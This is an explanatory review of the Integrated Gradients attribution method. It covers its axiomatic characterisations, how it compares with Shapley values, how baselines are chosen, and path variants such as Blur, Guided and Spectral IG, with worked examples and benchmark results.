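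Lundstrom and colleagues restore the result by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. Only averages of monotone path methods satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b). They leave open whether, without the new axiom, some method outside the path family could satisfy the original four.

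### The repaired theorems

Non-decreasing positivity still allows infinitely many paths and averages over paths. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves four theorems that narrow these down to IG.

One theorem adds affine scale invariance, which requires that a feature's units and zero point not affect its attribution. A temperature should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit if the model converts it correctly. IG is the only method using a single monotone path that has both this property and symmetry preservation. The new axiom closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found, because we can choose units and zero points so that every changed feature goes from 0 to 1. These features then have the same baseline value and the same input value, so the 2017 argument shows that the path must be straight, and it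 stays straight when the units are converted back. Strengthening the symmetry axiom alone is not enough, because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found a counterexample to that version too.

Another theorem shows that IG is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the features' values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the output is 216 and IG gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for dividing the return on pooled investments than for explaining a network.

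Symmetric monotonicity compares attributions per unit of change, meaning a feature's attribution divided by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. If the slope of model F for feature i is no greater than the slope of model G for feature j everywhere between baseline and input, then i's attribution per unit of change in F must be no greater than j's in G. The axiom also requires that a feature equal to its baseline value get zero attribution. Together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity again singles out IG. The proof first shows this for products of powers, by comparing features with equal slopes, and then extends it to other smooth functions by approximating them with polynomials.

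The fourth theorem starts from those products of powers. For F = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), IG divides the output in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets 100/101 of it and x₂ gets 1/101. IG is the only method that always divides such products in proportion to their exponents and whose attributions for a smooth function are the limit of its attributions for the function's Taylor approximations.

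These proofs start with smooth functions, but ReLU networks have creases where the slope changes abruptly. For networks that combine smooth layers with ReLUs, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the symmetric monotonicity theorem either by adding non-decreasing positivity or by comparing the effects of small finite changes instead of slopes. They also replace every ReLU with softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + e^(cz))/c, which approaches the ReLU as c grows. The IG attributions of the smoothed network then approach those of the original, provided that the path doesn't run along a crease. The results also cover max functions, since max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, but they don't determine attributions where IG is undefined.

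All four theorems derive the straight path from their axioms, so Sarpong and Commey are mistaken when they object that each characterisation fixes the path in advance. They also object that each fixes the class of methods in advance. The theorem based on symmetry preservation does cover only methods that use a single monotone path, but the other three cover attribution methods in general, as long as they use one baseline. The case for IG therefore depends on how convincing one finds proportionality, symmetric monotonicity or the rule for exponents, all of which are less obvious than completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that one method is best for every purpose.

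### Comparison with Shapley values

The main alternative to IG is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members. For a model with a baseline, the features are switched one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, in every possible order. A feature's attribution is the average change in output when it is switched. Each order corresponds to a monotone path along the edges of the box between baseline and input, so for n features the Shapley value is the average of the attributions from n! paths. It satisfies the same six axioms as IG, which is why the uniqueness theorem based on symmetry has to exclude averages over paths.

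Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley value on min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path (α, 3α), x₁ is always the smaller value, so the output has slope 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, and IG gives attributions of 1 and 0. In the Shapley calculation, the first feature to switch from its baseline to its input value has no effect because the other is still 0, and the second produces the whole rise. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets one half. IG attributes the whole rise to the feature that limits the output, while the Shapley value splits it because neither feature could raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

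The example also shows a weakness of IG. If x₂ is 0.9 instead of 3, it becomes the limiting feature, and IG gives it the whole output of 0.9. So raising x₂ from 0.9 to 3 lowers its attribution from 0.9 to 0, although a higher x₂ never lowers the minimum. IG therefore lacks what economists call demand monotonicity. The Shapley attribution of x₂ rises from 0.45 to 0.5, but the Shapley value lacks proportionality. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), it gives 170 and 46, which doesn't match the 5:1 ratio of the inputs. IG's attributions also change abruptly as x₂ passes 1, and Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that ReLU or max functions can make IG attributions very sensitive to small changes in the input.

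*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) connects the Shapley value to integrated gradients (IG) by dividing each feature's change into many small steps and treating each step as a separate player. When the steps are taken in random order, all the features advance at nearly the same rate, so the path stays close to the straight line from the baseline to the input. For a smooth function, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps approaches its IG attribution as the steps get smaller.

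IG needs far less computation than an exact Shapley value, whose computation time grows exponentially with the number of features. The Shapley calculation also evaluates mixtures of input and baseline, such as a photograph with some of its pixels black, which may look less natural than the dimmed photographs on IG's path. But the Shapley calculation doesn't need gradients, so it also works for decision trees.

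Shapley's uniqueness theorem doesn't specify a model's output when only some of the features are present. The version above fills in the missing features from a baseline, and another averages the result over many baselines. A third takes the average output over training examples that match the input on the features that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this conditional version can credit a feature that the model ignores. Their model outputs y², and the data also include a feature x. The average output is about 2.5, and a single rare example has x = 5 and y = 5, with an output of 25. Knowing that x is 5 identifies that example, so it fixes the output at 25 just as knowing y does. The two features therefore split the rise equally, and x gets about 11.25.

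The same thing happened with real data when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from the records of 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the other seven, while the baseline version gave them zero. Shapley's theorem still holds, but the conditional version applies its axioms to averages that depend on correlations in the data as well as on the model. Such scores may indicate which measurements carry information about the prediction, but they don't show which ones the model uses.

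### The baseline as a free choice

All the theorems about IG take the baseline as given. IG satisfies the axioms from any baseline for which its integral exists, so two people who follow the axioms can get different explanations by choosing different baselines, as in the earlier x₁x₂ example. Sarpong and Commey, who use a similar example, consider both explanations valid because they answer different questions. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) similarly concludes that the axioms determine the attributions once someone has chosen a path, but leave the choice of path open.

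Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. For example, someone refused a loan may want to hear only about factors they can change, such as their education. If the baseline uses the applicant's own age, age gets an attribution of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi also concede that in some situations no baseline is more compelling than another.

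## Choosing a neutral baseline

According to Sundararajan and colleagues, most deep networks have a natural baseline at which the prediction is neutral, such as the black image in object recognition. But the literature uses "neutral" in at least four senses:

- The model's score is near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check for this, because the attributions then add up to almost the whole score and the reader can ignore the baseline.
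- The model is undecided. With two classes, each has a probability of 0.5. With more classes, the prediction has maximum entropy, which means that all classes are equally probable.
- The input contains no signal, like a picture without any objects. Many papers call this missingness.
- The input is typical, like a patient with average values.

In object recognition, the first two senses nearly coincide, because a network that is undecided between 1,000 categories gives each a probability of 0.001, which is close to zero. They differ in a hospital model with two outcomes, where a score of 0 is a confident prediction of survival and a score of 0.5 is a very high risk of death. In the MIMIC-III records, 11.5 per cent of adult admissions ended in death, so a well-calibrated model would predict about that risk on average. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30 per cent, the attributions sum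 to +30 points from a zero-risk baseline, +18.5 points from an average-risk baseline and −20 points from an undecided baseline. The undecided baseline makes the patient look safe, although the risk is more than twice the average.

A baseline with a near-zero score can still contain signal. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a tiny adversarial change to a photograph of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant". If this image is the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, some of the attributions will reflect the microscope. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, so that the attributions describe only the input.

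An undecided prediction has the same weakness. Suppose a model's logit is x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is the evidence for a disease and x₂ the evidence against it, and a patient has the values (5, 1). The model is undecided at both (0, 0), where there is no evidence, and (5, 5), where there is strong evidence on both sides. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the attributions are 5 and −1. With (5, 5), they are 0 and 4, because the patient's x₁ equals the baseline's and the evidence against the disease is weaker than at the baseline.

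Absence of signal is hard to represent in most networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* traces the idea of absence to game theory, where a player is either in a coalition or out of it. A pixel, however, always has some value. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) reports Ancona and colleagues' observation that a value chosen to mean "absent" can also occur as an ordinary value.

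In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) propose a baseline that represents neutrality instead of missingness. For multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of successive layers, they look for a baseline at the model's decision threshold, so that the Shapley values explain why a prediction lies above or below it. This is useful if the threshold triggers an action, such as refusing a loan. But the computation their search needs grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, and they leave recurrent networks and regression, which predicts a quantity instead of a class, to future work.

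### Three baselines for one prediction

The earlier example F = x₁x₂ with input (2, 3) shows how much depends on the choice.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | How did both features together raise the output from 0 to 6? |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | Why is the output 6 and not 1, as it would be if both features were 1? |
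| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | With x₂ already at 3, how much did x₁ add? |

For the baseline (1, 1), the path is (1 + α, 1 + 2α). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 2, and x₁ changes by 1, so its attribution is 2. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1.5, and x₂ changes by 2, so its attribution is 3. The attributions sum to 5, which equals the change in output from 1 to 6. They are complete for all three baselines, so checking completeness doesn't help in choosing between them.

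Checking that the baseline scores zero cannot settle the choice either. Every baseline of the form (0, b) scores zero, and the resulting attributions are 3 + b for x₁ and 3 − b for x₂, so varying b can give x₁ any share of the output.

### Common baselines and their faults

In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues found little research on how the baseline affects IG. They tried several baselines on ImageNet photographs, mostly judging the results by eye, and described a weakness in each.

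The usual baseline is all zeros, which for an image normally means black, so black pixels get no attribution. In a photograph of a killer whale, IG failed to highlight the black parts of the animal. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. This follows from the definition of IG, which treats a feature at its baseline value as absent, even though a black pixel can be part of the object. With a zero baseline, a blood sugar of zero would likewise get no share of the predicted risk, although it is fatal.

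The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on how the data were prepared. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that standardising the inputs subtracts each feature's mean, so zero becomes the average input. If two teams both report a "zero baseline", one may therefore have used an empty input and the other an average one.

Using the mean openly avoids this confusion. Morasso and colleagues report that Arras and colleagues got better benchmark results with a mean image or mean colour than with zeros. But the mean may not match any real case. If half the patients are on a ventilator and the data record this as 1 or 0, the mean is 0.5, a value no patient has. The median is less sensitive to extreme laboratory values, but the medians of separate features may still form a combination that no patient has. The output at the mean input also generally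 differs from the mean output. For example, if F(x) = x² and x is equally often −1 and 1, the output at the mean input is 0, while the mean output is 1.

Blurring the photograph to make a baseline removes detail without introducing a foreign colour. However, blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so IG gives most of the attribution to edges and fine texture. If the blur is so weak that the object is still recognisable, the baseline score is already high and there is little change left to explain.

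A random-noise baseline has no fixed colour, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it as free of signal as a black one. But some of its pixels nearly match the photograph by chance and get almost no attribution. These pixels differ from draw to draw, so averaging the attributions over many draws reduces the effect. Another version adds Gaussian noise to the photograph itself. As the amount of noise increases, this baseline goes from almost the same as the input to nearly pure noise.

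The maximum-distance baseline sets each colour value to whichever end of its range is farther away. Every value then changes by at least half the range, so no colour is ignored. But dark pixels become bright and bright pixels dark, which produces a crude negative of the photograph in which the object's outline may still be visible. Sturmfels and colleagues object that this baseline contains too much information about the original to represent missing information.

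For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the list of numbers that represents each word with zeros. No word has this representation, so the baseline is not a valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so all zeros is the limiting case of an unimportant word. In their translation network they kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence, so only the words in between could receive attribution. The path from the baseline to the input still passes through points that correspond to no sentence, where the network's behaviour is uncertain.

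### Measured effects

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured the effect of the baseline using 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. Their metric, DiffID, is an insertion score minus a deletion score, so higher is better. The insertion test adds a photograph's pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and measures the network's confidence in the class. The deletion test removes pixels from the full photograph in the same order. With a good ranking, confidence rises early during insertion and falls early during deletion. In the paper's main comparison, IG with a black baseline scored 0.256 for insertion and 0.097 for deletion on this network, for a DiffID of 0.159.

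The sensitivity test compared a zero baseline, an image filled with the mean colour and a blurred copy of the input. It also included two variants of IG that use curved paths. Guided IG first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients, and Spectral IG adds the image's coarse structure before its detail.

| Method | Zero | Mean | Blurred | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
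| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Switching from zeros to a blurred baseline nearly doubles IG's score. It also cuts Spectral IG's lead over IG from 0.189 to 0.010 and puts IG ahead of Guided IG. Kim and colleagues correctly emphasise that Spectral IG depends least on the baseline, but in the same figures, much of its advantage over IG comes from comparing the two at IG's worst baseline.

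The main comparison has a related problem, because its methods do not all start from the same baseline. Blur IG, which gradually sharpens a blurred picture, had a DiffID of 0.312 on this network, about twice the 0.159 for IG with a black baseline. Ordinary IG with a blurred baseline reached 0.304 in the sensitivity test, so most of Blur IG's lead probably comes from its baseline rather than its path.

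These figures come from one network and one score, so they don't prove that blurring is best. The insertion and deletion tests also have to replace missing pixels with something, and a method may score better when its baseline resembles that replacement. But the differences are large enough that a comparison of attribution methods means little unless it reports the baselines.

### Searching for an undecided input

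Morasso and colleagues call a baseline optimal if it meets three conditions. First, it must be neutral, meaning that the model's output there favours no class. With two classes, the baseline therefore lies on the decision boundary, where the probability is 0.5. Second, it must lie within the range of the data, because the network's behaviour elsewhere is unreliable. Third, it must be the boundary point closest to the input, because a path from a distant baseline may cross the boundary several times and mix slopes from unrelated parts of the boundary.

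Their search starts from an input and checks which class the model predicts. It then picks a random example of the other class and moves towards it, taking larger steps the further the probability is from 0.5. It repeats this, changing direction whenever the prediction changes, until the probability is close enough to 0.5. Many runs produce a set of boundary points, and the user takes the one nearest to the input. A boundary point must exist between any two examples that the model assigns to different classes, because a continuous network's output can't go from below 0.5 to above it without reaching 0.5.

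The researchers tested the search on four artificial datasets. Two had two features, one had three, and the last consisted of 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 features each, of which 53 were informative. In two dimensions, the points it found lay on the exact boundary, as computed by the program SplineCAM. In the examples shown, IG gave only positive attributions when the baseline was the nearest boundary point, but both positive and negative ones when the baseline was far away or outside the data.

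The positive signs largely follow from the geometry, although Morasso and colleagues treat them as evidence of accuracy. The shortest line from a smooth boundary to the input leaves the boundary at a right angle, which is also the direction of the gradient there. Each feature therefore changes in the direction that raises the score of the predicted class, and its attribution is positive as long as the gradient doesn't turn much along the way. In the earlier example with logit x₁ − x₂ and input (5, 1), the nearest undecided point is (3, 3). With that point as the baseline, both attributions are 2. The feature x₂ is evidence against the disease, but here it counts in favour of the disease because its value is below 3.

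If the baseline is the nearest point on the decision boundary, feature i of a linear logit with coefficients wᵢ always receives a share wᵢ² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²) of the attribution. This share is the same for every patient, so the only patient-specific information in the attributions is how far the prediction is from the boundary. The shares also depend on the units, because changing the units changes which boundary point is nearest. If x₁ is recorded in units ten times smaller, its coefficient might fall from 1 to 0.1 and its share from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. IG from a fixed baseline doesn't change with the units.

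To see whether a higher or lower feature value favours a class, Morasso and colleagues recommend examining the average slope separately from the change in that value. This gives the direction of the effect, but the attribution itself no longer shows which features count against the prediction. Their method may still suit someone who wants to know what small change would have left the prediction undecided. They acknowledge that they tested it only with IG and artificial data.

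### Training a model to be neutral

Another solution is to choose an input that contains no signal and train the model to give it a neutral prediction. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) did this in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*. They trained networks to predict whether a molecule binds to a protein, using artificial labels that followed known rules, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl group". Their baseline was an empty molecule, with all atom and atom-pair features set to zero.

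Training a network only on real molecules does not push its score for the empty molecule towards any particular value. The researchers therefore added the empty molecule to the training data. Each batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 copies of the empty molecule labelled as binding and 33 copies labelled as not binding. If the network gives the empty molecule a probability p of binding, the usual training loss averages −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p) over these copies, which is lowest at p = 0.5. The trained networks gave the empty molecule a score of 0.5.

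McCloskey and colleagues chose a baseline score of 0.5 because it is far from the scores of both classes. The attributions then sum to 0.47 for a molecule with a predicted probability of 0.97, and to −0.48 for one with a probability of 0.02. With a baseline score of zero, the second molecule's attributions would sum to only 0.02, which leaves almost nothing to explain why the network gave it a low score.

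The networks still separated the classes almost perfectly on new molecules, although two thirds of each batch was empty. But the labels contained no noise, so the task was easier than predicting real binding. Where the attributions highlighted atoms outside the rule, they helped the researchers make small changes to molecules that led the network to misclassify them.

The same method can produce other baseline scores. Labelling 11.5 per cent of the copies of an empty patient record as deaths would push the model's predicted risk for that record towards 11.5 per cent, the average in MIMIC-III. But the developer has to plan for this before training, and it changes the model. A hospital that has bought a finished product can't do it. Training on the empty input also doesn't make the intermediate inputs more realistic. Halfway along the path, every feature value of every atom is halved, and the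 training data contains no such molecule.

### When there is no null state

Regression models have no decision boundary on which to place a neutral baseline. Higgs and colleagues examine this case with Lorenz-63, a system of three equations that meteorologists use as a simple example of chaos. Its state moves around two lobes and switches between them at irregular times. They trained a small network to predict the three variables a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly, and then applied several attribution methods.

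They conclude that a "null" state is ambiguous for such a system. The all-zero state satisfies the equations, but the system never reaches it in normal operation. The mean state is a common alternative, but in systems with many variables it may never occur either. For a weather forecast, the baseline could be the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another run of the same model with slightly different starting values, though none of these is neutral in every sense.

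With the mean state as the baseline, IG gave all three variables little importance near the centre, between the lobes. But the gradients with respect to x and y were largest there, because a small change can send the system to the other lobe. The attributions were low because states near the centre are close to the baseline, which leaves little change to attribute. Reading them as a lack of influence would be a mistake, because this is where the forecast is most sensitive to further changes.

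### One convention or a baseline for each question

The main argument for a fixed convention is that it makes results comparable, because if everyone used the same baseline, differences between two methods or two patients couldn't come from the choice of baseline. A convention also prevents people from trying several baselines and reporting the one that gives the most convenient explanation. For example, a lender who used a rejected applicant's own income as the baseline value could truthfully report that income received no attribution. Kim and colleagues followed the convention of using a black image for IG and several other methods, which makes their results easier to compare with earlier ones.

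The argument against a conventional baseline is that people ask different questions about the same prediction. Higgs and colleagues describe a study by Mamalakis and colleagues in which a network estimates the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the attributions explain why the network predicted 15.4°C and not 0°C, and they are spread over the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explain why 2022 was warmer than that period, and they highlight land and the oceans at middle latitudes. With a projected map for 2025, they explain only why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler, and they are small. A scientist studying global warming needs the second baseline. Attributions from a zero baseline would be accurate, but few people want to know why the prediction differs from 0°C.

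Higgs and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline to suit the scientific question and reporting it with every attribution. Sarpong and Commey also call for reporting it, because they think every attribution method rests on assumptions. The evidence favours this position for explaining individual predictions, since no baseline is neutral in all four senses for every model and using a conventional baseline would only hide the choice. A convention makes more sense for benchmarks, which compare methods, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest testing more than one baseline even there.

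Choosing a baseline to fit the question still leaves room for manipulation unless people fix both before they see the attributions. In a hospital, the question may be why a patient's risk has risen since the last measurements or why it is higher than a comparable patient's. These questions need different baselines, and neither baseline has to be free of information.

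## Averaging over several baselines and changing the path

When no single baseline is convincing, one remedy is to average the attributions from many baselines. Another is to replace the straight line from the baseline to the input with a path that avoids unrealistic inputs.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw baselines at random from a reference dataset D, usually the training data, and average the IG attributions. They call the method expected gradients:

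EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x, x′)]

Here IGᵢ(x, x′) is the attribution of feature i for input x and baseline x′, and E is the average over the baselines in D.

Take F = x₁x₂ with input (2, 3) again, and let D contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1). IG gives 3 and 3 from the first baseline and 2 and 3 from the second, so the averages are 2.5 and 3, which sum to 5.5. To see where this total comes from, start with completeness for a single baseline, Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x′) = F(x) − F(x′), and average both sides over D. F(x) stays as it is because it doesn't depend on the baseline:

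Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = F(x) − E[F(x′)]

The outputs at the two baselines are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the attributions total 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. Using the mean baseline, (0.5, 0.5), would give a total of 5.75, because the output there is 0.25. If D contains all of a hospital's patients, the attributions add up to the difference between one patient's predicted risk and the average predicted risk.

Computing a full path for every baseline would take a long time. Erion and colleagues instead draw a random baseline x′ and a random position α together, multiply xᵢ − x′ᵢ by the slope at that point, and average over many draws. Each draw requires computing one gradient. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. They designed the method for training, where they penalise a network for undesirable attributions, such as ones spread over too many features.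 One draw per example is enough during training because the errors average out over many steps. They used 100 draws for the attribution maps in their figures.

On synthetic data with correlated features, expected gradients did better than IG on 17 of 18 scores based on keeping or removing the highest-ranked features, but by small margins, such as 3.73 against 3.67. The reported p-value of 0.00007 was calculated as if the 18 scores were independent, although they come from the same data.

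### What averaging fixes and what it hides

Averaging mainly fixes the problem of features that match the baseline, because few features match every reference. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) notes that averaging also lowers the chance of one baseline dominating the result. Averaging over baselines works for Shapley values too, in a version Sundararajan and Najmi call Random Baseline Shapley.

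The choice of baseline becomes a choice of dataset, which matters just as much, as Merrick and Taly's loan example showed.

Averaging can also cancel out opposite effects. For a linear model, the average attribution is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the mean of feature i in D. Suppose half the reference patients have a blood pressure 20 points above this patient's and the other half 20 points below. Blood pressure then gets an average attribution of zero, even though its attribution relative to each reference patient is not zero. Showing the spread of the attributions over the references would reveal this.

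Averaging over baselines can cancel every attribution. According to *A General Taylor Framework*, a common choice of reference distribution is Gaussian noise centred on the input itself. For a linear model, xᵢ − x′ᵢ then averages to zero for every feature, so every attribution is also zero.

### Baselines made from the input

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, avoid a reference dataset by taking all their baselines from the straight line between one starting baseline and the input. They prove that the average then reduces to a single integral in which later slopes count more. If the baselines are spread evenly, the slope at position α gets weight α:

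PSIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

This method takes no longer to compute than IG. The attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output along the line. If the slopes contain random noise, the variance of the attributions is a third of IG's. Simulations on three simple functions confirmed this reduction.

However, the attributions shrink too. For a linear model they halve, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58 per cent of its former value, so the noise grows relative to the attribution. The weights are also larger near the input, where saturation makes slopes small. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the attribution is 0.25, whereas IG correctly gives 1, the rise in f from the starting baseline to the input.

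Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, build baselines that take some feature values from the input and the rest from a default example. Their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, averages IG over a sample of these baselines to approximate Shapley values. In small maze tasks with known Shapley values, it ranked the agent's moves more accurately than IG with a zero, mean or random baseline. On 500 ImageNet photographs, removing its highest-ranked pixels had about the same effect as removing those ranked highest with a zero or mean baseline. The evidence that it explains images better is therefore mostly that its attribution maps looked right to the researchers.

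### Unrealistic inputs on the straight line

The intermediate inputs are still unrealistic when the baselines being averaged over are real examples. The midpoint between two photographs, for instance, looks like a double exposure. Such inputs are out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the training data), and the network's slopes there may have little to do with how it handles real inputs. Completeness still holds, so checking the sum of the attributions doesn't reveal the problem.

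A point on the path can be unrealistic even when each of its features is realistic on its own. A genotype, for example, records whether a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each genetic variant. Rounding every intermediate value to a whole number makes each entry valid, but nobody in the data may have that combination. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) therefore routes the path through the genotypes of people in the training set.

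The problem can be serious in language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that the slopes are large near the baseline, where the inputs are least realistic, so this part of the path dominates the integral. At intermediate positions, words such as "and" often had the highest attributions. The paper concludes that IG performs poorly for large language models. Part of its evidence is that the highlighted words look irrelevant, but a model may use words that a person would not.

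### Blurring

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, want a path that only destroys information as it leads away from the photograph. Mixing in random noise can create spots and edges that were never there, and the network may respond to them. Their method, Blur IG, starts from a heavily blurred copy and gradually sharpens it. If L(α) is the photograph after a Gaussian blur of variance α, pixel i gets

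∫ ∂F(L(α))/∂Lᵢ × ∂Lᵢ(α)/∂α dα, with α running from a large value down to 0

As Gaussian blur increases, no bright spot gets brighter and no dark spot gets darker. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem that Gaussian blur is the only smoothing operation that has this property and treats all directions and scales alike.

To test whether the blurred pictures were more natural, they took 50 photographs from each of 100 classes and recorded the last wrong label the network gave before it recognised the object. For lemons, this was most often "ping-pong ball". They then measured its distance from the right label in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. The average was 8.59 steps for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a noise baseline, a small difference.

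They also measured how well the attributions separated pixels inside a human-drawn box around the object from those outside it. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 9,684 ImageNet photographs, Blur IG scored 0.738 and IG with a black baseline scored 0.710. Averaging IG over a black and a white baseline raised its score to 0.729, which achieved most of Blur IG's gain without a new path. On 141 retinal photographs, where the annotations marked signs of diabetic eye disease, Blur IG scored 0.831 and IG with a black baseline scored 0.828. AUC is higher when attributions fall on the object, but the network may have relied on the background, in which case accurate attributions could score poorly.

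Blur IG needs about as many gradients as IG, and it also shows at which level of detail the network recognises something. Most of the attribution for a steel arch bridge came from coarse structure, while for a Maltese dog most came from fine detail. Because the path doesn't depend on the model, the method satisfies completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and sensitivity (b). It doesn't satisfy symmetry between arbitrary pixels, which Xu and colleagues consider inappropriate for images because a pixel's position matters.

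Blur integrated gradients still uses a baseline, although "Attribution in Scale and Space" says that the method eliminates it. The baseline is the most blurred picture, and the attributions sum to F(x) minus the model's output for that picture. A rule produces the picture, but the user still has to decide how much blur removes all information.

### Low gradients first

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, found that slopes along the straight line are often large in directions that have little to do with the change in output. Irrelevant pixels accumulate attributions there. Their method, Guided IG, chooses the path step by step. At each point, let S be the set of features with the smallest absolute slopes among those that have not yet reached their input values. Only these features move:

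γᵢ′(α) = xᵢ − x′ᵢ if i is in S, and 0 otherwise

In practice S contains the lowest tenth of the features. The attributions then follow from the general path formula.

For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (1, 1) and input (2, 3), both slopes are 1 at the start. Since x₂ has to increase by more, it immediately rises above x₁, which makes the slope for x₁ larger. From then on, x₂ moves alone to 3 with a slope of 1 and gets an attribution of 2. Then x₁ moves from 1 to 2 with a slope of 3 and gets 3. IG gave 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, so the new path reverses their ranking without changing the total of 5.

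The path can stray far from the straight line, so Kapishnikov and colleagues place evenly spaced anchors on the line and make the path pass through each one. They measured AUC as in the Blur IG tests. The table compares a black baseline with an average over two random ones.

| Method | ImageNet, black | ImageNet, random | Open Images, black | Open Images, random | Retina, black | Retina, random |
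|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.557 | 0.600 | 0.833 | 0.791 |
| Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.630 | 0.607 | 0.619 | 0.510 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.704 | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.863 | 0.792 |

On retinal photographs, Guided IG without anchors does much worse than IG, and with random baselines it is close to chance. On Open Images, another collection of everyday photographs, it beats IG by 0.073, but by only 0.007 when both use random baselines.

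Another test used closed paths, which go from a photograph through two random points and back. The attributions from each path cancel those from the same path in reverse, so the average over all closed paths is zero for each pixel. Over 10,000 closed paths per network, the mean squared deviation from zero was 3.6 to 5.2 times as large for IG as for Guided IG. Guided IG's advantage may come partly from its design, which keeps attributions small.

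Guided IG needs about as many gradients as IG, but each step depends on the one before, so a graphics processor can't compute the steps for one image in parallel. It satisfies completeness, both sensitivity axioms and implementation invariance. Kapishnikov and colleagues also prove that it preserves symmetry. Interchangeable features with equal values have equal slopes, so they move together. Guided IG generally doesn't satisfy linearity, because a weighted sum of two models has its own path.

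### Coarse structure first

Spectral IG, by Kim and colleagues, fixes the order in advance from the picture itself. It treats the difference between input and baseline in each colour channel as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns Pᵣ with strengths σᵣ. In natural photographs, strong patterns mostly capture large shapes and weak ones capture texture and noise. The path adds the strong patterns first:

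γ(α) = x′ + Σᵣ φᵣ(α) σᵣ Pᵣ

Each φᵣ rises from 0 to 1 over a stretch of the path whose length is the overlap ω. With ω = 0.4, the value used, the strongest pattern is complete at α = 0.4, while the weakest ones start at about 0.6. At ω = 1, all patterns grow together and the method reduces to IG.

The researchers tested it on three image datasets with three classifiers each, and it had the highest DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, in seven of the nine combinations. They also replaced the highest-ranked pixels of CIFAR-10 images with average values and retrained the network so that it could adapt to the altered images. With half the pixels replaced, accuracy fell to about 30 per cent, lower than with any other method's ranking. This is better evidence than the DiffID scores, because after retraining, accuracy is less likely to fall just because the images look strange.

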